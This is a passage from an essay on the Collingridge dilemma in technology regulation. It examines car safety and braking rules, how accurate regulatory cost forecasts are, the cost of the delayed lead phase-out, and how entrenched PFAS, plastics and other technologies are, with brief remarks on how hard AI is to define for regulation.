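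Other countries changed their roads after cars had become common, and kept the changes. The Netherlands began to slow traffic on residential streets and build separate cycle paths on a large scale in the 1970s, when most Dutch households already had a car. Its road deaths fell from more than 3,200 in 1972 to fewer than 700 in 2023. Safer cars account for part of that fall, but the Dutch experience suggests that American road design was hard to change for political as well as physical reasons.

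American standards have also done little for people outside the car. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety features saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, but only about 2,900 of these were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, then fell to just over 7,000 in 2024. Taller pickups and sport utility vehicles account for part of the rise, because they tend to hit people in the chest or head. A pedestrian's risk of dying also increases with the speed of the vehicle, by one estimate from 10% at 23 miles an hour to 50% at 42.

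Crashes of all kinds still caused nearly $1.4 trillion of harm in 2019, including lost quality of life, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*.

### The automatic braking rule

Automatic emergency braking could protect people outside the car as well as those in it. Sensors detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and the car brakes if the driver does not. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95% of their new American cars and light trucks. They have now met the last part of that promise, which covered heavier pickups and vans, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute. But the standard was low. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles an hour in a single test at 12 or 25 miles an hour.

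A federal rule issued in May 2024 demands much more, requiring new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year and set a compliance deadline of September 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review it. The lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply or in what form, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

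On 24 November 2026 the government proposed to move the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. These problems are a reason to allow more time, but they also show that the voluntary promise had not produced the performance the rule requires. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA had already postponed adding pedestrian braking to its five-star safety ratings by a year, after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures (Claims Journal, 2025, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*).

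The 2029 deadline stands until the agency completes the change. If the better brakes spread as slowly as airbags did, they will reach 90% of cars in about 2042 under the current deadline, or 2044 under the proposed one.

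## How to count the cost of acting late

Making petrol without lead cost American refiners about $2 billion a year. Each year that the lead stayed in, it probably did many times that much damage to people's health. Late control therefore looks more expensive if its cost includes the harm done in the meantime, as it does in the pessimistic reading. The optimistic reading includes only the price of the control, which is how Collingridge defined control cost.

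Even the price is less certain than it looks, because few people go back to check what a rule cost.

### How often forecasts are wrong

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the best-known check, compared regulators' forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution or safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. Other surveys also found more overestimates than underestimates, though the difference was not always as large. Three of the surveys below come from a review, *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011), and the last comes from *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018).

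| Survey | Rules | Forecast too high | Too low | About right or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| White House budget office, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| EU rules, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The rows can't simply be added up, because the budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, and five of Morgenstern's six overestimates come from a single study of household appliances. Industry's forecasts have a worse record. Simpson describes a 1997 study of twelve rules in which they were always too high, and more than double the later figure in eleven cases.

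Newer work is more cautious. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. In the longer working paper, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) could judge the total cost of only three, and found that two forecasts were probably too high and one was about right. They drew no general conclusion about whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. EPA (2014) had the same trouble with its own four case studies because it could not get enough data on what companies had spent.

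Simpson, an economist at the EPA, also argues that frequent overestimates do not prove bias. Suppose a control has a three in four chance of costing £80 million and a one in four chance of costing £160 million. The average is £100 million, so that is the best forecast, yet it will be too high three times out of four. The average ratio of forecast to realised cost will also be above one:

¾ × (100 ÷ 80) + ¼ × (100 ÷ 160) = 1.09

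Simpson found 18 rules with usable figures for both forecast and actual costs, and tested whether the forecasts were right on average. He could not rule out that they were, but with so few rules the test could detect only a large bias. He thought the bigger problem was that individual forecasts were so often far off.

### Total cost and unit cost

A rule's total cost is the cost per factory (or per tonne of pollution) multiplied by the number of factories or tonnes. Suppose a ministry expects 100 factories to spend £1 million each, but 40 of them turn out to be clean already or ignore the rule. The total is then £60 million instead of £100 million, even though the forecast per factory was right, and the rule also cuts less pollution than expected.

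In an earlier version of the study, with 25 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) found that the EPA's forecasts of unit cost were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. The EPA overestimated total costs more often than unit costs because it overestimated how much pollution its rules would remove.

Rules that let companies trade permits or pay fees were an exception. Regulators overestimated the costs of seven of the eight such rules, and there was too little evidence to judge the eighth, the American limit on lead in petrol. When companies can choose how to comply, they tend to find methods that the regulators did not consider.

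### Why forecasts run high

Regulators get much of their data from the companies they regulate. A company surveyed about a rule that may never take effect has little reason to pay engineers to look for a cheap solution, so it quotes the price of equipment already on the market. It may also exaggerate in the hope of stopping the rule.

Consultants working for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that a limit on sulphur in diesel would close refineries and make the United States a net importer of diesel. Schink and Singer (2012) report in *Economic Analysis of the Implications of Implementing EPA's Tier 3 Rules* that in 2010, with the limit in force, the country's net exports were 458,000 barrels a day. They were writing for the makers of pollution controls, who profit from strict limits, and exports depend on much besides sulphur rules, but the prediction was still badly wrong.

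Regulators have their own reasons to estimate costs on the high side. A court may strike down a rule if its costs look understated, so officials often estimate an upper limit based on technology already in use. They hear loud complaints from companies when a forecast is too low and hardly any complaints when it is too high. They also tend to soften a rule late in the process without revising the estimate.

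Forecasters find it hardest to account for how people will respond once they have to comply. In the early 1970s, American officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took steps to avoid this and had to destroy three.

Some forecasts look too high only because the rule came late. If protests delay a rule for several years, engineers can use the time to find cheaper methods. Harrington and colleagues point out that the original forecast may then have been about right for the year it was made. An actual cost below the forecast is therefore good evidence that late control was affordable, but not evidence of what early control would have cost.

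### Why realised costs can look too low

Some rules cost little because companies don't fully follow them. American steelmakers spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule on coke oven fumes, mainly because many did not fully comply. Under a 1978 rule on workplace lead, employers relied on respirators and hygiene instead of cleaning the air as officials had planned. This protected workers for less money, but years later the air in many plants still contained far too much lead.

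Other costs shift outside the scope of the study. The EPA expected its 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers $70 million in the first year. It then let them use paraquat, which worked so well that they saved about $400,000 a year. But that figure excludes the environmental damage paraquat causes, much as the refining cost of unleaded petrol excludes the cleanup of MTBE.

The hardest problem is estimating what would have happened without the rule. American power stations cut their sulphur emissions after a 1990 law, but about two million tons of the reduction would have happened anyway, largely because deregulated railways could deliver low-sulphur coal more cheaply. Oil prices collapsed soon after the 1985 rule on leaded petrol, hiding any effect the rule had on the price at the pump. Harrington and colleagues found that nobody had re-estimated the cost of that rule, and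 none of the studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed had done so by 2021. The refiners' own figure of 2 cents a gallon is a reasonable but incomplete estimate.

### A rule that cost more than expected

In 2010 the EPA issued a rule requiring fuel companies to blend growing amounts of renewable fuel, such as ethanol, into petrol and diesel. Companies that blend too little must buy credits from others, so the price of a credit gives an upper estimate of what the rule adds to the cost of fuel. In 2013, according to Morgenstern, the credit price reached up to fifteen times the EPA's forecast. Speculation probably explains part of the peak, but typical prices were also well above the forecast.

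The EPA had relied on a substitute that hardly existed, ethanol made from grass and farm waste. It expected factories to make large amounts of it, but few did. It also expected petrol to cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close. Limits on how much ethanol ordinary petrol may contain made matters worse, and the agency had to reduce the amounts it required.

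CFC users found substitutes faster than almost anyone had forecast, but fuel companies did not, so a government can't assume that a high cost forecast will turn out to be wrong. Governments can also underestimate the cost of simple technology. The extra brake light in the rear window of American cars cost about twice what the government had predicted.

### What the delay over lead cost

Acting late also saves money, because nobody pays for the control in the meantime. A fair account has three parts:

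net cost of delay = harm during the delay − control costs avoided during the delay + extra cost of changing over late

For leaded petrol, the harm is by far the largest part of the cost. Lead damages children's brains, and in adults it raises blood pressure and contributes to heart disease and strokes. In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. People born in the late 1960s lost around six points each.

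Some of that lead came from paint, pipes and food. If petrol caused half the loss, its share is 412 million points. From the government conference of 1925 to the end of 1987, when the last banked lead rights expired, is about 62 years:

412 million ÷ 62 = 6.6 million IQ points a year

In a 1997 review of the Clean Air Act, the EPA valued an IQ point at $3,000, mainly for lost earnings. At that value, the yearly loss was about $20 billion. The EPA also estimated that 22,000 more people, with a range of 7,000 to 54,000, would have died prematurely in 1990 if the government had not controlled lead since 1970. It valued each death at $4.8 million. The table compares these losses with the yearly cost of removal, at 2 cents a gallon on 100 billion gallons.

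| Leaded petrol in the United States | Amount per year | Billions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| IQ points lost, average for 1925–87 | 6.6 million | 20 |
| Early deaths in 1990 without controls, low estimate | 7,000 | 34 |
| Early deaths in 1990 without controls, central estimate | 22,000 | 106 |
| **Cost of making petrol without lead** | **2 cents a gallon** | **2.6** |

All the figures for harm are uncertain. No national survey measured Americans' blood lead before 1976, so McFarland and his colleagues had to infer earlier levels from the amount of lead in petrol. Their total leaves out people who died before 2015, and I have only assumed that half of it came from petrol. Deaths are even harder to estimate. The EPA's figures for 1990 include some lead from industry and assume the heavy traffic of that year, so they are too high for most of the period. But a 2018 study led by Bruce Lanphear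 linked 412,000 American deaths a year to lead from all sources, nearly twenty times the EPA's central figure. Poverty and other differences between people with high and low blood lead may explain part of that link.

Most of these doubts don't change the result of the comparison. Even without counting deaths, removing the lead was worthwhile if an IQ point was worth more than about $400. If petrol caused only a quarter of the IQ loss, the yearly damage would still be almost four times the cost of removal.

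An early ban might have cost more per gallon. At the top of the rough range for 1925, alcohol would have added 17 cents a gallon in 1983 money. Americans bought perhaps half as much petrol in an average year of the delay as they did in the 1980s, so the total would have been about $11 billion a year in 1990 dollars. That is still less than the cost of the IQ loss alone. Removing lead late was therefore very costly once the harm done during the delay is counted, even though replacing it was cheap by then.

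### Which version each count supports

The general studies find that regulators have overestimated costs more often than they have underestimated them. If we count only the price, this adds to the evidence from leaded petrol against the strong version of Collingridge's claim. A government that gives up on a control because of its forecast cost will sometimes give up on one it could have afforded. But the studies do not settle the weak version, which also depends on the cost of early control.

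Counting the harm makes the weak version much more convincing. That version clearly holds for lead, and for asbestos, where deaths and compensation far outweigh the price of substitutes. Counting the harm matters less for CFCs, because governments acted before most of the possible damage had happened.

Counting this way can include harm that entrenchment did not cause, because any harmful technology does more damage the longer it stays in use. If all of that damage counts, the weak version is true of almost every harmful technology and does little to explain why control is difficult. Much of the delay over lead came from poor research and political choices. The phase-out itself, which took about fourteen years in the United States, is the part of the delay most clearly due to entrenchment. If lead use had fallen steadily over that time, the harm would have equalled seven years at the full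 rate, or about 46 million lost IQ points.

The harm from acting late does not support the strong version of the Collingridge dilemma, because greater harm gives a government more reason to act. *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Clark, 1987) reports that the agency's analysis of lead in petrol supported a much stricter limit, which raised the rule's estimated net benefits by $6.7 billion.

An inflated forecast can instead make the strong version of the dilemma come true, by leading a government to abandon a control. Studies of forecasting cannot show how often this happens, because an abandoned control has no actual cost to compare with the forecast.

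## Whether these cases are a fair test

Historians know a lot about these six technologies partly because governments eventually controlled them. A phase-out produces cost estimates, court cases and follow-up studies, and there is much less to study when nobody tries to control a harmful technology. The six cases are therefore weak evidence of how often late control fails.

### How selection distorts the record

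Suppose 60 technologies turn out to be harmful after they are in wide use. Governments control 12 of them, try to control another 18 but give up, and leave 30 alone. Late control then fails or never starts in 80% of cases, as the strong version of Collingridge's claim predicts. But a historian who looks only at completed phase-outs will find 12 successes and no failures.

Nobody knows how many phase-outs have succeeded and how many have failed. Even if all six cases count as successes, the strong version of the dilemma could still be right if there were at least seven failures. Some of the six are also doubtful successes, since many buildings still contain asbestos and most of the world's coal plants are still running.

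Selection can also make late control look harder than it is. The European Environment Agency gathered its case studies to draw lessons from late action, so they contain a lot of it. A control that works without much trouble, such as a mild official warning that leads a paint company to replace a pigment, attracts little attention. A complete list would include these easy successes as well as the forgotten failures.

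### What researchers have studied

In *Phase-out* (2023), Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues reviewed 870 publications from 1970 to 2021. They searched a large database for English-language articles that mentioned a phase-out together with words about policy and the environment. They sorted the articles by target, motive, industry, policy and region, relying mostly on titles, abstracts and keywords.

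Chemicals and other substances were the target in 61% of the publications, technologies such as nuclear power in 31%, and processes such as dumping waste at sea in 5%. The publications cover more than 120 targets, including dark roofs and battery cages for hens, but researchers often study the same few. Lead, ozone-depleting chemicals, farm chemicals and fossil fuels are among the ten most common, so at least four of the six cases here come from well-studied groups.

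Early studies were mostly about pollution and poisoning, while 56% of those from 2020 and 2021 were about climate change. About half the publications described a policy. Laws, bans and binding standards were the most common kind, followed by planning tools such as target dates. Taxes, subsidy reform and voluntary agreements have appeared more often since the 2000s.

These figures count publications, so a hundred articles about CFCs would count as a hundred even though they describe one phase-out. The search also left out the word "ban", so it probably missed many studies of asbestos and DDT. It would have missed car safety altogether, because cars were not being phased out. However, the collection includes proposals that no government had adopted, such as ending the use of kerosene in aircraft, so it is not limited to successes.

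Trencher and colleagues found few studies that compare very different targets, little work on Africa or South America, and little evidence about which policies work best. They also found little sign that a phase-out meets less resistance when it affects only a few industries, because a single industry with a lot to lose is often well organised. In a chapter of Koretsky and Stegmaier's book, Rinscheid and two colleagues drew on a similar set of 868 publications. They asked how far lessons from "successful" phase-outs apply to other places and problems, but left the question to future research.

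### PFAS, a phase-out that has barely begun

PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry, according to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*. These bonds make PFAS useful in frying pans and firefighting foam, and also make them last for decades in soil and water. Companies have manufactured them since the 1940s. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 PFAS exist and more than 1,400 are in use.

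The EU was among the first to restrict PFAS, but many remain unregulated. Each restriction takes five years on average, and companies often replace the banned chemical with another PFAS. Even if officials could handle 50 chemicals at a time, restricting 1,400 would take 140 years.

Five countries therefore proposed in 2023 to restrict the whole group at once. *Universal PFAS Restriction*, a summary by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, dates the start of the formal process to July 2021 and the final opinion of the EU chemicals agency's economic committee to 19 November 2026. The committee supported the restriction, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is due in early 2027.

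A drawback of the broad proposal is that, as the European Court of Auditors found, the EU has started no other new procedure to restrict PFAS since the five countries made it. A third of member states made no targeted checks on the existing restrictions between 2020 and 2025. The EU has continued to act under a separate law on persistent pollutants, which now covers a family of PFAS with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, according to Générations Futures' *Les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026).

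PFAS lack some of the conditions that helped with CFCs. They have far more uses, and for some, such as making computer chips, companies say there is no adequate substitute. But PFAS do have fairly few producers, which is clearly not enough to make control quick. In 2023 ChemSec, a Swedish campaign group, named twelve companies that it said made most of the world's supply.

Officials also lack information. EU law is supposed to keep chemicals off the market until companies supply safety data, but the auditors concluded that this rule has remained largely theoretical for PFAS. Some eighty years after PFAS production began, governments face both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once.

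Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*, cites an estimate that PFAS cause €52 billion to €84 billion a year in healthcare costs in Europe. This is a cost of delaying restrictions, and the auditors did not examine what the restrictions themselves would cost the economy.

PFAS still provide only weak support for the strong version of the dilemma, because slow efforts to control them may yet succeed. Efforts to control CFCs also seemed stalled in 1984, three years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

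### Single-use plastics

Single-use plastics have hardly any installed stock to replace, since an item like a plastic fork is used for only a few minutes. By that measure, they should be one of the easiest technologies to give up. The EU banned plastic straws, cutlery and plates in 2021, and many countries restrict plastic bags. But according to the OECD, global use of all plastics roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, and packaging is the largest source of plastic waste.

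Control remained partial in 2026. *EU packaging regulation enters into force* (Houba, 2026) reports that a new EU packaging regulation began to apply that August. It immediately limited PFAS in food packaging, but requirements on waste reduction and recycling do not start until 2030. UN talks on a plastics treaty had ended in August 2025 without agreement, partly because oil-producing countries opposed limits on production. Earlier in 2025, President Trump had ordered the American government to stop buying paper straws.

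Single-use plastics have many substitutes, but none works as well and as cheaply for most uses. Some substitutes are also hazardous. In 2023 Belgian researchers found PFAS in 18 of the 20 brands of paper straw they tested, though at low levels. Unlike the CFC makers, which could sell the replacements, a petrochemical company gains little when a café switches to washable cups.

### The missing comparison

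A researcher testing the weak version of Collingridge's claim would want to compare a country that controlled a technology early with one that controlled it late. Such pairs are rare. Countries gave up leaded petrol and asbestos at different times, but nearly all did so after the product was in wide use. The Dutch study of asbestos compares the actual ban in 1993 with a hypothetical one in 1965.

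Even a real pair of countries could mislead, because countries do not choose their phase-out dates at random. Suppose replacing a product costs £10 per person in country A, which has a good substitute, and £50 in country B, which does not. A bans the product in 1970 and B in 1990. Early control then looks five times cheaper, even if waiting added nothing to B's cost. Waiting can also look cheaper than it is if, as with unleaded petrol, the later country's costs are low partly because the earlier one acted first.

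A fair comparison would need countries that had similar incomes and industries but acted at different times for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a court ruling. Researchers would have to count the harm done in the country that acted late, whatever the early country lost by using a worse substitute, and any early restrictions on technologies that turned out to be harmless.

American seat belt laws meet part of this standard because states passed them at different times. But every state already depended on cars by then, so comparing states shows how many lives the laws saved, not whether safer cars would have been cheaper to introduce in 1920.

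### Measuring entrenchment in advance

Testing the control horn also requires a way to tell how entrenched a technology is before anyone tries to control it. Otherwise, defenders of the claim could dismiss any successful phase-out by saying that the technology was not very entrenched, and no evidence could refute them. This should have worried Collingridge, because he followed Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation.

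Collingridge's own signs of an inflexible technology, such as heavy capital spending, are a better start because people can observe them beforehand. A similar, simple measure is how long equipment that depends on the technology would stay in use without controls. The table compares rough estimates of that time with how long controls took.

| Control | Years of use left | Years from decision to full effect |
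|---|---|---|
| American ban on DDT for most crops, 1972 | Under 1 | About ½ |
| British closure of coal plants, 2015 | About 1 | 9 |
| American limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | About 11 | 14 |
| German closure of coal plants, 2020 | About 14 | 18 (planned) |
| Removal of asbestos from British buildings | Decades | No deadline |

The coal estimates assume a plant lasts 44 years, the average for British plants that closed after 2000. The petrol estimate is the time new American cars take to make up about nine-tenths of the cars on the road.

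The controls rank in the same order on both measures, which suggests that people can predict response time fairly well. But there are only five controls, chosen with hindsight, and British coal took much longer than the measure implies. The measure also does not predict cost or whether a government will act at all, so plastic forks would score close to zero whether or not any government restricted them.

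The total value of the equipment can be a worse guide to entrenchment. It made CFCs look extremely entrenched in the 1980s, although the Montreal Protocol did not require owners to scrap anything. A useful measure would count only the equipment that a particular control would force owners to scrap early.

The EU's plan for PFAS could provide a better test. Researchers could record, for each use, how long the products last, how much the best substitute costs and how many companies would have to change. They could then publish a forecast of which uses will take longest to end, and check it in the 2030s.

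### Technologies that are hard to define

Most of the six cases concern things an inspector can identify. A chemist can measure the lead in a litre of petrol, and a coal-fired power station is hard to hide. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson warns that some technologies have no clear boundary. His examples include synthetic biology, cloning, nanotechnology, climate engineering and artificial intelligence.

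In each case, people use one name for many activities with different risks. Parson expects debates about the name to become polarised or get stuck on definitions. A rule based on the name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and developers may escape it by slightly changing their methods. Researchers easily got around clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research this way. Regulators also find the risks harder to foresee because so much depends on how people use the technology.

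PFAS pose a milder form of this problem. Companies can avoid a ban on one chemical by switching to a similar one, but chemists can at least define the whole group by its structure. No laboratory test can settle whether a computer program counts as artificial intelligence. Software also does not wear out, so governments could not rely on gradual replacement, which removed most of the cars that needed leaded petrol.
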